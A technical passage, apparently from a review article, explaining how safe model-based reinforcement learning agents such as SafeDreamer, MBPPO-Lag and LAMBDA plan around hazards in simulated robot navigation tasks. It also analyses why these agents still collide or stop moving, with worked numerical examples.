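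Suppose the robot is moving faster, and the predicted unsafe steps rise to 6, 5, 3, 2 and 2. No sequence is safe, so the agent uses the fallback and selects D and E, which have the lowest cost. One turns hard left and the other hard right. Their mean steering value is -0.05, which steers the robot almost straight into the hazard. The standard deviation is now 0.75, so the next round will include many turns in both directions. The search will probably settle on one side, but the rounds may run out first. If they do, it matters how the agent picks its final plan. Liu and colleagues' agent performs the best sequence it simulated, while Huang and colleagues' agent draws a new one from the final distribution without checking it.

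Liu and colleagues explain why the filter works better near a hazard than a simpler method, which subtracts a large penalty from the reward for each predicted violation and then runs the ordinary cross-entropy method. Suppose that only 4 of the 500 sequences are safe. If the agent uses penalties and must choose 12 elites, 8 of them will be unsafe, and these will pull the next round's samples back towards the hazard. With the filter, the agent uses only the 4 safe sequences.

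However, the filter can leave the agent with too few sequences to search well. If only one sequence passes, Liu and colleagues' rule makes it the only elite. The standard deviation then falls to zero, and the search ends with that sequence even if its reward is poor. Huang and colleagues' minimum prevents this but makes their agent ignore reward more often.

### Judging a plan by its worst case

Two networks in an ensemble can predict different paths for the same actions, one safe and one unsafe. Liu and colleagues' robust cross-entropy method resolves such disagreements in favour of safety. Each of the *B* networks simulates the whole sequence separately. If $s^b_{t+1}$ is the state that network *b* predicts after step *t*, the agent scores the sequence by

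$$\text{reward} = \sum_t 0.98^t\, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} r(s^b_{t+1}), \qquad
\text{cost} = \sum_t 0.4^t\, \max_b\, c(s^b_{t+1}).$$

The agent averages the reward over the networks, but at each step it uses the highest cost that any of them predicts. Suppose four networks place the robot 26, 24, 22 and 18 centimetres from the centre of a hazard with a radius of 20 centimetres. The average distance is 22.5 centimetres, so an agent that used the average position would treat the step as safe. An agent that uses the highest cost treats it as unsafe, because one network places the robot inside the hazard.

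The discount factor of 0.4 does not affect which sequences pass the filter, since any predicted violation makes the cost positive. It does affect the fallback, where it strongly favours plans that delay violations. In an eight-step plan, a violation on the first step counts as 1, while violations on all seven later steps add up to only about 0.67. The agent therefore prefers a plan that is safe for one step and unsafe for the next seven to one that is unsafe only on the first step. This makes some sense if replanning is likely to find a way out before the later violations happen. But the discount also discourages the agent from crossing the edge of a hazard quickly, which is sometimes the best option.

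Taking the worst case helps only with errors that the networks do not share. If all four place the robot 5 centimetres too far from the hazard, the worst-case prediction has the same error. The method also makes false alarms more common. If each network independently predicted a violation on 2% of safe steps, an agent with four networks and eight-step plans would reject nearly half of all safe plans. Real errors are not independent, which should make the rejection rate lower, but adding networks can only make the agent more cautious.

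### Training a policy inside the model

Online planning takes a lot of computation. With Huang and colleagues' settings, the agent simulates 45,000 steps to choose one action. In background planning, the agent simulates experience during training and uses it to improve a policy, which then chooses actions without a search.

MBPPO-Lag uses a learned model to train a policy with PPO-Lagrangian. The agent runs its current policy in the real environment for several episodes and trains the model's eight networks on the results. It then runs the policy in simulation, where a randomly chosen network predicts each step. This makes it harder for the policy to exploit the errors of any one network. The agent calculates the reward and cost advantages from these simulated episodes and updates the policy and the Lagrange multiplier, much as PPO-Lagrangian does with real episodes.

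After each update, the agent compares the new policy with the previous one in each network. If the new policy earns more reward in over 66% of the networks, the agent continues to train in simulation. Otherwise it returns to the real environment to collect more data. The test does not measure cost, so an update that makes the policy safer but lowers its reward will normally send the agent back to the real environment.

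The simulated episodes are shorter than real ones because errors accumulate over long simulations. A shorter episode naturally has a lower total cost, so comparing it with the full cost limit would make the policy seem safer than it is. Jayant and Bhatnagar therefore multiply the limit by a factor β, which they set to 0.02, lowering the limit from 18 to 0.36. Setting β to the ratio of the episode lengths (80 simulated steps to 750 real ones, or about 0.11) would give a limit of about 1.9, but they found that this scaling still led to violations because the predicted cost contains errors too. Smaller values of β reduce cost further but also reduce reward.

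*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) presents LAMBDA, an agent that trains its policy in a world model that works from images. Training an ensemble of such large models would take a lot of compute, so LAMBDA trains one and records the average and spread of its weights during training. It can then draw new sets of weights from a normal distribution with that average and spread. Each set is a slightly different world model that, in principle, fits the data about as well.

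The agent runs the same policy from the same starting state in several of these models. For each model it estimates the total reward and total cost, using critics for what happens after the simulation ends. It then takes the highest reward and the highest cost, even if they come from different models. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of plausible models, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_R(\pi, p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} J_C(\pi, p) \le d.$$

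Suppose five models predict rewards of 8, 10, 9, 12 and 7, and costs of 14, 22, 18, 20 and 31. The average cost is 21, which would satisfy a limit of 25. LAMBDA instead uses the highest predicted reward, 12, and the highest predicted cost, 31. Because that cost exceeds the limit, LAMBDA increases the penalty on cost.

Optimism about reward encourages exploration. If one plausible model predicts a high reward for an unfamiliar route, the agent has a reason to try it, and the real result will correct the model if it was wrong. Trying the route would also reveal an optimistic error about cost, but only through a collision. As and colleagues expect pessimism about both reward and cost to make the agent explore too little. They assume the true environment is among the plausible models. If it is not, the real cost may exceed even the highest prediction.

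MBPPO-Lag uses its model as a simulator and learns by comparing the outcomes of different actions. LAMBDA's world model is differentiable, so LAMBDA can calculate how a tiny change in the policy would alter each simulated state, and therefore the predicted reward and cost. It then adjusts the policy in the best direction. It penalizes cost using the augmented Lagrangian.

A learned model can also be useful without planning. Safe SLAC, which Huang and colleagues use for comparison, learns a compressed representation of images and combines it with a Lagrangian method. According to Huang and colleagues, it doesn't use the model for online or background planning, so it can't reject an action because of a simulated collision.

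### SafeDreamer

SafeDreamer combines online and background planning with the Lagrangian approach. Its three variants all use the same world model. OSRP stands for online safety-reward planning, and BSRP for background safety-reward planning.

| Variant | How the agent chooses an action | How cost affects the choice |
|---|---|---|
| OSRP | Searches at every step | Filters sequences by cost, then ranks them by reward |
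| OSRP-Lag | Searches at every step | Filters sequences by cost, then ranks them by reward minus λ times long-term cost |
| BSRP-Lag | Follows a trained policy | Penalises long-term cost while training the policy |

Training begins with data from a random policy. In each update, the agent draws 64 recorded sequences of 16 steps, trains the world model on them and converts the recorded images into model states. From these states it simulates 15 steps with its current policy, and it uses those steps to train the reward critic, the cost critic and the policy. It also runs episodes in the real environment, choosing actions by search or with the policy, and adds the results to its data.

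In the online variants, the policy learns to maximise reward without regard to cost, and it supplies candidate sequences for the search. It adds 25 sequences to the 500 random ones when the inputs are vectors, such as sensor readings, but none when they are images. The added sequences help the search find rewarding plans sooner, and the cost filter removes those that appear unsafe.

The filter has to compare a cost limit for the whole episode with a simulation of only 15 steps. SafeDreamer assumes that cost will continue at the same rate. If $J_C^H$ is the predicted cost over the planning horizon *H*, *L* is the episode length and *b* is the cost limit, a sequence passes if

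$$\frac{J_C^H}{H}\,L < b.$$

This is equivalent to scaling the limit down by *H*/*L*, the proportional adjustment that Jayant and Bhatnagar found too lenient, but SafeDreamer starts from a much lower limit. With *H* = 15, *L* = 1,000 and *b* = 2, the predicted cost over the 15 steps must be below 0.03. A single certain violation would extrapolate to a cost of about 67 per episode. Even with the usual limit of 25, the predicted cost would have to be below 0.375. So although the CMDP allows some cost on average, the filter rejects almost any plan in which the model clearly predicts a violation.

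The same arithmetic magnifies small errors. If the cost decoder predicts 0.002 per step in a completely safe place, the total over 1,000 steps is 2, so no plan can meet a limit of zero. Huang and colleagues set the limit at 2 for image tasks because, they explain, small positive predictions could otherwise disqualify every plan and make the agent too cautious to learn the task. With vector inputs, the agent can calculate the cost from the model's reconstructed observation without the cost decoder, and for those tasks they set the limit at zero.

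The filter cannot detect a hazard that the robot would reach on step 16. OSRP-Lag addresses this with a cost critic, $V_C$, which estimates the cost beyond the simulated steps. The agent works backwards from the last simulated state, where the estimate is simply $V_C(s_H)$. For each earlier state it calculates

$$\hat C(s_t) = c(s_t) + \gamma\big[(1-\kappa)\,V_C(s_{t+1}) + \kappa\,\hat C(s_{t+1})\big].$$

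The constant κ determines how much the agent relies on the simulation. At κ = 0 it would use one simulated cost and then the critic, and at κ = 1 it would use the critic only at the end of the simulation. Huang and colleagues use 0.95, which gives about half the weight to the full simulation and half to shorter ones.

Suppose two sequences have no predicted violations within the horizon. One has an estimated reward of 5.0 but ends with the robot heading quickly towards a hazard, so its long-term cost is 12. The other has a reward of 4.5 and a long-term cost of 1. OSRP chooses the sequence with the higher reward. With a multiplier of 0.1, the maximum in these experiments, OSRP-Lag scores the sequences at 3.8 and 4.4 and chooses the safer one. OSRP-Lag adjusts the multiplier by PID control, using the cost of real episodes.

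A cost critic is hard to train because most states lead to little or no cost and a few lead to very high cost. SafeDreamer compresses the costs with the function $\text{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, which turns a cost of 1 into 0.7 and a cost of 100 into 4.6. The critic then predicts probabilities for a set of fixed values on this scale. These techniques, which come from DreamerV3, reduce the influence of rare, very large costs on training. The critic is still unreliable, so Huang and colleagues leave it out of the filter. An overestimate by the critic can therefore change the ranking of the plans that pass the filter, but it can't cause every plan to be rejected.

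BSRP-Lag skips the search and trains its policy to maximise estimated reward minus a penalty on estimated long-term cost, again using the augmented Lagrangian. To bring the cost closer to zero, Huang and colleagues apply the limit to the sum of the cost estimates over the simulated steps rather than their average. With 15 steps, the agent therefore treats the same predicted cost as 15 times higher. BSRP-Lag can work with a limit of zero on some tasks, but then needs more data.

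Which form of planning worked better depended on the task. On the Button task, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag. Huang and colleagues think this may be because searching at every step helps the agent respond to the moving gremlins. On the Push task, the best technique is for the robot to wedge its head into a gap in the box and push. BSRP-Lag learned this, but the online variants had trouble finding it, possibly because they could search only a limited number of short action sequences before each action.

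## Why do agents with learned models still hit hazards?

An agent that rejects every plan with a predicted collision will avoid hazards as long as its predictions are right and it finds a safe plan in time. SafeDreamer had very few violations when Latyshev and colleagues tested it, though it also gave up a lot of reward. Three planners that Younger tested on levels 1 and 2 of the Goal task had many more violations, even with a buffer of at least 10 centimetres around every hazard. Two of them only sample action sequences, and a quarter of their episodes ended in a violation. The third refines a sampled plan by adjusting all its actions together, and 21% of its episodes ended in a violation.

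### Small errors add up

When an agent predicts 15 steps ahead, every prediction after the first starts from a predicted state that is already slightly wrong. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this the compounding error phenomenon.

How bad it can get depends on the largest error the model makes in a single step, ε, and on the Lipschitz constant, *L*. This constant is the largest factor by which one step can widen the gap between two states when the agent takes the same action in both. If $e_k$ is the gap between the predicted and the real state after *k* steps, then

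$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \epsilon, \qquad e_0 = 0,$$

and therefore

$$e_k \le \epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

The term $L\,e_k$ is the existing error after one more step scales it, and ε is the new error. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves the bound using the real environment's *L*, while *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) uses the learned model's *L*.

The table shows the bound for a model that can be wrong by 1 centimetre per step. A hazard has a radius of 20 centimetres, so an error of that size could make a route through its middle appear to pass along its edge.

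| *L* | Error bound after 10 steps | Error bound after 15 steps | First step at which the bound exceeds 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 15 cm | 21 |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 32 cm | 12 |
| 1.2 | 26 cm | 72 cm | 9 |

*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) argues that *L* is usually above 1 in chaotic systems and in tasks with a lot of physical contact. In the Push task, which involves contact, a small difference in where the robot touches the box may determine whether the box slides forward or turns aside.

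Even on an empty floor, an error in speed turns into a growing error in position. Suppose the model overestimates the effect of braking, and at each step its predicted speed falls another 0.1 centimetres per step below the real speed. The predicted position is then about 10 centimetres short of the real one after 15 steps and 21 centimetres short after 21. The general bound is much larger. With position in centimetres and speed in centimetres per step, *L* is about 1.6 here, which gives a bound of over two metres after 15 steps. Because this is a worst case, it gives little idea of the error in an ordinary run. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) therefore measures the error directly, by simulating a run and comparing it with the real one at every step.

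The bound can also be too optimistic, because ε has to cover every state the simulation passes through. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) points out that wrong predictions may take the simulation outside the training data. A model's accuracy on recorded steps is a poor guide to its accuracy there.

A robot that replans can still avoid a hazard after mispredicting its position at step 15 by 30 centimetres, because the prediction usually improves as the robot approaches and has fewer steps to predict. The error causes a collision if it persists until the robot is too close to brake or turn.

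This may be why all of Younger's planners became safer when he extended the planning horizon from 10 steps to 20 or 30. If accumulated error were the main cause of their violations, longer horizons would probably have made them less safe. But he trained a separate model for each horizon, on recorded sequences of matching length, so the improvement may have come from the models rather than the longer horizon.

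### The search favours plans the model gets wrong

The agent compares hundreds of plans and keeps those with the best predicted outcomes. A plan may rank well only because the model is wrong about it, so prediction errors affect the chosen plans more than the others, which makes the errors more harmful.

In a search with 500 sequences, 400 might cross a hazard and 100 might be safe. If the model recognises 98% of the crossings, the other 8 still pass the cost filter and make up about 7% of the sequences that pass. But a route across a hazard tends to reach the goal sooner, so these 8 may well have the highest predicted rewards. An agent that keeps ten elites would then keep all 8, so crossings would make up 80% of the elites even though the model missed only 2% of the crossings. The next round's samples would concentrate around them. Background planning can lead to the same result more gradually,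 because each update makes the policy more likely to do whatever earns reward in the model.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as safe if it never ranks the worse of two policies above the better one. A model with large errors can therefore be safe if the errors affect all policies alike, but even tiny errors can make a model unsafe if two policies perform almost equally well. The paper argues that accurate prediction is necessary for efficient planning but not sufficient for safe planning. It also derives a horizon within which a slightly weaker version of the definition is guaranteed to hold.

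A cost critic introduces a similar bias. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes how, in methods like Q-learning, an agent that is over its cost limit updates the critic using the lowest estimated cost among the next actions. If four actions all have a true future cost of 2 and the critic estimates 1.2, 1.8, 2.3 and 2.7, the estimates are right on average, but the agent uses 1.2. Further updates carry this underestimate back to earlier states, where risky actions begin to look safe. The paper discusses constrained reinforcement learning in general, but its argument is also relevant to model-based agents that use a cost critic to estimate costs beyond the planning horizon.

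An agent with an ensemble of networks can treat disagreement among them as a warning, but the networks can also agree on wrong predictions. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 recorded runs of a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. They then added a slippery region in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement within the ensemble stayed low across the whole area, even though the predictions for the slippery region were wrong. All the networks had learned from the same recordings, none of which contained a slippery region.

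Existing safety filters, which override actions they estimate to be unsafe, did not prevent collisions in this test. One relied on ensemble disagreement. Another checked whether its safety estimates were consistent with each other, but estimates from the same wrong model can be consistent and still be wrong. However, the difference between the predicted and observed states rose as soon as the car entered the region. This test is harder than Safety Gym, where the physics stay the same after training. It shows that ensemble disagreement can miss a serious error, but it does not measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

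Younger looked for exploitation on the Goal task and found little. For each plan his agents carried out, he compared the predicted return with the actual return. The predictions were too high by about 2 with a 10-step horizon and about 2.5 with a 30-step horizon. These errors were large, since the average returns were mostly between 0.4 and 2.6, but they were nearly the same for every planner. He also expected some overestimation because he had trained the model's value estimates to reflect better-than-average actions.

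A planner that samples more action sequences should also run into more of its model's errors. When Younger raised the number of sampled sequences per round from 512 to 65,536, the violation rate on level 1 rose from 18% to 26% for the cross-entropy method, but only from 23% to 24% for the other sampling planner. On level 2, the rate barely changed for either planner. Each figure comes from about 120 episodes, so the eight-point increase could be due to chance.

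### Accurate on average, wrong at the edge

Designers train a dynamics model to minimise its average prediction error, but the agent needs the model to rank plans correctly. Researchers call this difference objective mismatch. *Predictive but Not Plannable* argues that even good one-step accuracy controls planning only indirectly, because errors compound. Hazards make the mismatch worse, since the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge. For example, a robot may incur the full cost 19.5 centimetres from the centre of a hazard and no cost at 20.5 centimetres, but a prediction that confuses these positions is off by only a centimetre and adds almost nothing to the average error.

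A search for the most rewarding safe plan favours routes through the places where the model's cost predictions are least reliable. This is because the shortest safe route round a circular hazard touches its edge, and a wider route takes longer. On level 1 of the Goal task, a model that is never wrong by more than 2 centimetres can misjudge the cost only within 2 centimetres of a hazard's edge. The eight rings of floor where this is possible cover about 4.5% of the area, so the model is right about cost in at least 95% of places, but the shortest safe routes round the hazards pass through those rings.

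Younger's results fit this explanation. On level 2, 37% of episodes with his own planner ended in a violation without a buffer, compared with 13% with a 10-centimetre buffer.

A world model for images may also leave out a distant hazard, because doing so changes its loss very little. The loss covers every pixel, and the hazard may occupy only 20 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 image. A model trained only on reward and cost might do worse still. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely.

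Ablations by Huang and colleagues, which changed one part of SafeDreamer at a time, suggest that the image loss does more good than harm. Without it, SafeDreamer's cost on SafetyPointGoal1 did not fall, and its reward rose more slowly. On SafetyPointGoal2, which has more objects to track, using a larger code for each image reduced cost more.

Collisions are also rare in the training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes the neglect of rare events in its list of common failures in model-based methods and names unbalanced data as the cause. One remedy is to give unsafe examples more weight in the cost loss. If 2% of steps are unsafe, a model that has not learned to recognise hazards minimises its loss by predicting a 2% chance of cost everywhere. If each unsafe example counts *w* times, the best constant prediction becomes

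$$p = \frac{0.02\,w}{0.02\,w + 0.98},$$

which is 17% for *w* = 10 and 50% for *w* = 49. The weight thus makes it much more expensive for the model to miss a hazard. But it also raises the predicted cost of safe states that resemble unsafe ones, and an agent that overestimates cost may stop moving.

Huang and colleagues tried several weights with BSRP-Lag, the variant of SafeDreamer that acts without searching. They trained it for 1 million steps on SafetyPointGoal1 and 2 million on SafetyPointGoal2. The weight affected how the cost changed during training on both tasks, and they concluded that a higher weight "might aid in the cost's reduction". They suspect that a higher weight compensates for the rarity of unsafe steps and so helps the cost model learn faster. They recommend tuning the weight for each environment, so probably no single value works everywhere.

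Training data from real settings may contain no unsafe examples. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, describe robots whose operators step in whenever a collision is close. The recordings end in states that are technically safe, even though the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle a moment later. According to Xue and colleagues, existing methods often treat all of this data as equally safe. An agent trained that way could learn that driving fast towards a wall is safe.

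### Collisions that are already unavoidable

An agent that predicts perfectly can still hit a hazard if it predicts the collision too late to avoid it. Suppose a robot is moving towards a hazard at 5 centimetres per step, and each step of braking reduces its speed by at most 0.5 centimetres per step. It needs ten steps and 22.5 centimetres to stop. If it is 22 centimetres from the hazard's edge and cannot steer round it, it has not yet violated the safety constraint but can no longer avoid doing so.

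An agent that simulates four steps at full speed looks 20 centimetres ahead. The hazard first appears in its plan when the edge is less than 20 centimetres away, which is too late for the robot to stop. With five steps, whether the agent notices the hazard in time depends on exactly where the robot is when the edge comes within range. With six steps, the robot always has room to brake.

Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. They assume that the violation comes soon, within some number of steps $H^*$, whatever the agent does. In the example, $H^*$ is at most ten, the number of steps the robot needs to stop. The designer only has to specify which states are violations, since identifying the irrecoverable ones would require knowing the dynamics.

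Their method, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), has no separate cost limit. It subtracts a penalty from the reward, and Thomas and colleagues calculate how large that penalty must be. They treat a violation as permanent, so the agent receives −*C* on every step from then on. Let $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest possible rewards per step, and γ the discount factor. At best, an agent that enters an irrecoverable state collects $r_{\max}$ for $H^*$ steps and −*C* for ever after, which gives a discounted total of

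$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that takes a safe action instead can stay safe for ever, and at worst it collects $r_{\min}$ on every step, for a total of $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. The safe action is better even in this comparison if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must be above 1.2 if $H^*$ is 10, above 4.5 if it is 100 and above 303 if it is 500. The required penalty grows with $H^*$ because a longer delay between the mistake and the collision gives the agent more time to collect reward, and discounting makes the penalty count for less.

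The calculation assumes that the agent knows the true dynamics. For a learned model, Thomas and colleagues prove a weaker result. Their model predicts a set of possible next states, which they assume always contains the real one, and the agent judges each action by the worst state in the set. If any action still has a value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the action the agent chooses is safe. Far from the training data, the set may have to be so large that no action meets this condition. The guarantee also doesn't cover the version of SMBPO they tested, which averages over the models in its ensemble instead of taking the worst case, because they found that averaging worked better.

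Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots (a hopper, a cheetah, an ant and a humanoid) that earn reward for moving forward. An episode ended if the robot committed a violation, which meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. SMBPO simulated ten steps ahead, which worked slightly better than five. It earned similar or higher returns than several model-free safe methods, with a fraction of the violations. Raising the penalty for violations reduced them substantially but also slowed learning.

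These results support planning a short way ahead when failure soon follows a mistake, as when a robot loses its balance. They are weaker evidence for doing so when navigating among hazards. A fast robot needs a long distance to stop, and the gremlins in the Button task move, so a robot may have to react to a gremlin that is still far away.

Prediction error and late detection also make each other worse. Xue and colleagues train a network to give a positive value to any state from which a violation is unavoidable, and they prove a lower bound on that value. If an unsafe state has a score of 1, a safe state has a score of −1 and a violation is certain after *t* steps, the value is at least

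$$-(1-\gamma^{t}) + \gamma^{t} - \gamma^{t}\,t\,K\delta,$$

where δ measures the model's error during simulation and *K* is a constant. With γ = 0.99 and *Kδ* = 0.05, the bound is 0.86 if the violation is two steps away, 0.36 if it is ten steps away and −0.18 if it is twenty steps away. At twenty steps, the theorem no longer guarantees that the network will recognise the danger. An agent needs a longer horizon to find these states early, but its predictions are less reliable over that horizon.

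### Too few safe plans to choose from

An agent that plans by sampling can choose a safe plan only if it samples one. If 90% of random actions are safe at each step, independently of the other steps, about 35% of 10-step sequences are safe (0.9 to the power of 10), but only about 4% of 30-step sequences. Out of 500 samples, about 174 would be safe at 10 steps and 21 at 30 steps. If 70% of actions are safe at each step, the shares fall to 2.8% and 0.002%, and 500 samples will almost certainly include no safe 30-step sequence.

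Steps are not independent, because a robot that is far from every hazard on one step will probably be far from them on the next. For the same share of safe actions, this should make fully safe sequences more common than the calculation suggests. But the agent usually needs a fully safe sequence when the robot is already heading for a hazard, and random sampling often fails to find one then. Suppose the robot has to brake with an average of at least half its maximum force over ten steps. The agent draws each step's force from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Random pushes forward and backward tend to cancel out, so only about 1 sequence in 1,300 brakes hard enough, and a round of 500 samples contains no such sequence about two times in three. Later rounds have a better chance, since the fallback keeps the sequences with the lowest cost and moves the distribution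 towards braking. But with only a few rounds, the search may end before it finds a sequence that brakes hard enough.

Younger notes that the chance of finding a safe sequence falls as the horizon grows and as the safe region shrinks. He adds that a planner's failure to find one does not show whether none exists or whether it drew too few samples. On the Goal task, a shortage of samples does not seem to have been the main problem, because drawing 128 times as many sequences did not reduce violations. Violations should have fallen if the planners had been missing safe plans that existed. However, the task has only two controls, which makes it fairly easy to sample. A 15-step plan consists of 30 numbers for Point, compared with 120 for Ant.

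In other cases, there may be no plan that meets the agent's own standard. On level 2, Younger's planner had the fewest violations with buffers of 10 and 20 centimetres, at 13% of episodes. With a half-metre buffer, the rate rose to 43%, higher than with no buffer. The forbidden circles around the hazards and vases then have a combined area of about 35 square metres, more than twice the floor area, so even allowing for overlaps, they can leave very little room. With this buffer, the planner found on 26% of steps that there was probably no acceptable plan close to the one it had, compared with 0% without a buffer. On those steps, it carried out a plan that broke its own rule.

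### Collisions with a perfect model

Huang and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with MPC:sim, an agent that used the same kind of search but tried out its action sequences in the true simulator instead of a learned model, so it had no model error. MPC:sim still struggled to stay safe among the moving gremlins of SafetyPointButton1. They attribute this to its limited planning horizon of 15 steps and its lack of a cost critic.

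That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out poor sampling. Simulating in the true environment is slow, so MPC:sim drew 150 sequences per round, compared with 500 for SafeDreamer. If 70% of random actions were safe at each step, about half of the 150-sequence rounds would contain no safe 15-step sequence, compared with 9% of the 500-sequence rounds. Separating the two causes would require giving MPC:sim either a cost critic with the same number of samples or more samples without a critic.

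The result shows that an agent can collide without any prediction error. SafeDreamer's ablations suggest that prediction error still matters a great deal for agents that learn their models, since changes to the world model alone affected how far the cost fell. Huang and colleagues also blame an inaccurate world model for the cost that Safe SLAC could not eliminate. The evidence for this is weaker, because Safe SLAC differs from SafeDreamer in other ways and does not plan with its model. When investigating a failure, Wang and colleagues recommend distinguishing wrong predictions by the model from unsafe choices that the planner made using correct predictions.

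Younger's data allow a rough check of this kind. His model includes a network that estimates the distance to the nearest violation, and the planner uses these estimates to test whether each plan stays outside the buffer and approaches the buffer slowly enough. A violation followed within the planning horizon on about 1 in 2,000 steps when the plan passed the test, and on about 1 in 30 when it failed. Depending on the planner, between 93% and 98% of violations followed a plan that had failed. With his own planner, only 12 violations in 720 episodes occurred without a failed test beforehand.

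In most cases, then, the agent collided despite a warning. The model may still have been partly at fault. A plan can fail the test by entering the buffer without touching the hazard, so the model may have predicted a near miss when the robot actually hit something. Younger also trained the network on measured distances, which change smoothly near a hazard, and an agent that learns from a cost of 0 or 1 may get fewer warnings. When his planner found no plan that passed the test, it had no backup and carried out the best plan it had.

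## Why do some safe agents stop moving?

Standing still in the Goal task gives a robot no reward and no cost, which is a better result than it gets from driving badly. An agent may stand still if driving seems likely to end in a net loss, or if every route it considers breaks its own safety rule.

Huang and colleagues point out that keeping the robot still is an obvious way to be safe, yet the earlier algorithms they tested either needed many updates to reach zero cost or never reached it on some tasks. An agent that stays still has usually learned to do so, and it can learn this in several ways.

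### When driving costs more than it earns

An agent with a Lagrange multiplier λ ranks policies by total reward minus λ times total cost. (The cost limit adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it does not affect the ranking.) Standing still scores zero. If a policy that moves earns a reward *R* at a cost *C*, it is better than standing still only if

$$R - \lambda C > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad \lambda < \frac{R}{C}.$$

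Latyshev and colleagues trained TD-MPC2, a model-based agent that ignores cost, for 5 million steps on SafetyPointGoal1. It earned a reward of 27.5 per episode at a cost of 52.3, so its break-even multiplier is 27.5/52.3, or about 0.53. At any higher price, an agent that drives this way would score better by staying where it started. (Training normally uses discounted totals, which would shift the exact value.)

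The break-even multiplier depends on the task. On level 2, TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward at a cost of 179, which lowers the break-even multiplier to 0.15. With the Car robot on level 1, it is 0.68. A multiplier of 0.4 would therefore leave reckless driving worthwhile on level 1 but make it worse than standing still on level 2. The OSRP-Lag variant of SafeDreamer caps its multiplier at 0.1, so if its estimates are accurate, the cost penalty alone should not make it stop moving on either level.

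An agent that is both careful and skilled has a much higher break-even multiplier. SPOWL, the agent that Latyshev and colleagues developed, earned a reward of 26.9 on SafetyPointGoal1 at a cost of only 1.5, so its break-even multiplier is about 18. A high multiplier can still do harm, because agents don't find policies like this immediately. An agent learns by making small changes to its current policy, and early in training it often cannot steer round a hazard, so the quickest way to reduce cost is to drive less. For example, an agent that could only drive like TD-MPC2 or stand still would meet a cost limit of 25 by driving in 48% of episodes, for an average reward of about 13. To meet a limit of 2, it could drive in only 4% of episodes, and its average reward would be about 1.

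PPO-Lagrangian's results on the same task look rather similar. When Latyshev and colleagues lowered its cost limit from 25 to 2, its cost fell from 19.7 to 13.5 and its reward from 14.5 to 8.5. If the agent had driven the same way but less often, its reward would have been about 9.9 at the lower cost. The stricter limit seems to have made the agent less productive without teaching it to avoid hazards any better, although the results varied a lot between runs.

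Overestimated cost can make careful driving look as bad as reckless driving. If a cost critic added a false 0.05 for each step of SPOWL's route, the estimated cost over 1,000 steps would rise from 1.5 to 51.5, and the break-even multiplier would fall from 18 to 0.52. This error changes the comparison only if it is larger for moving than for standing still, because an equal error at the starting position would make both policies look worse by the same amount. In practice the error is probably larger for moving, because a moving robot comes closer to hazards and reaches situations that the critic has rarely learned from. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) write more generally in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* that underestimating cost can lead to unsafe policies, while overestimating it can lead to timid exploration and poor results.

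An agent can overestimate danger if it treats every state shortly before a collision as dangerous. Hsu, Huang and Ha (2021), in *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning*, tested a model-free "intrinsic fear" agent that does this. A robot that passes close to a hazard without touching it may go through many of the same states as a robot that is about to hit it, so the agent learns to avoid both. In a Goal task with a small set of possible actions, the agent had 14% as many failures during training as PPO, the fewest of nine agents, but it also earned the lowest reward. In a task with moving traps, it had 70% as many failures as PPO, far more than most of the other agents designed for safety.

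CPO can become too cautious even though it doesn't carry a multiplier from one update to the next. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) shows this with a small example. The agent first chooses whether to move on to a second position, where one action earns a reward safely and the other may incur a cost. The best policy is to move on and then take the safe action. However, an untrained agent sometimes takes the risky action, so moving on increases its expected cost. Under a cost limit of zero, CPO ignores reward until the cost is gone, and the paper shows that its updates never make the agent more likely to move on. An agent that starts with a 10% chance of moving on can therefore never earn more than 10% of the best possible reward. The same could happen to a robot that learns to keep away from hazards before it learns to steer round them, since the way to the goal often leads past hazards.

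### When no plan passes the cost filter

An agent that plans online may idle even when the penalty on cost is low, because it rejects plans with too much predicted cost before it compares their rewards. SafeDreamer extrapolates a plan's cost to the whole episode, so with a limit of 2, a 15-step plan must have a predicted cost below 0.03. If the model falsely predicts a cost of 0.002 on every step, even on empty floor, every plan reaches 0.03 and is rejected, including one that keeps the robot still. The planner then ranks plans by predicted cost alone, so the position of the goal no longer influences what the robot does.

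The 0.002 figure is illustrative, since Huang and colleagues do not say how large these false predictions are. They also discount later costs slightly, which raises the threshold from 0.002 to about 0.00204 per step.

The robot may still move under the fallback. If the false predictions are about the same everywhere, the ranking depends mostly on noise, and the robot may make small, aimless movements. If the predictions are slightly higher near hazards, the robot will tend to retreat to an empty part of the floor and stay there. In both cases, it will incur little cost and make little progress.

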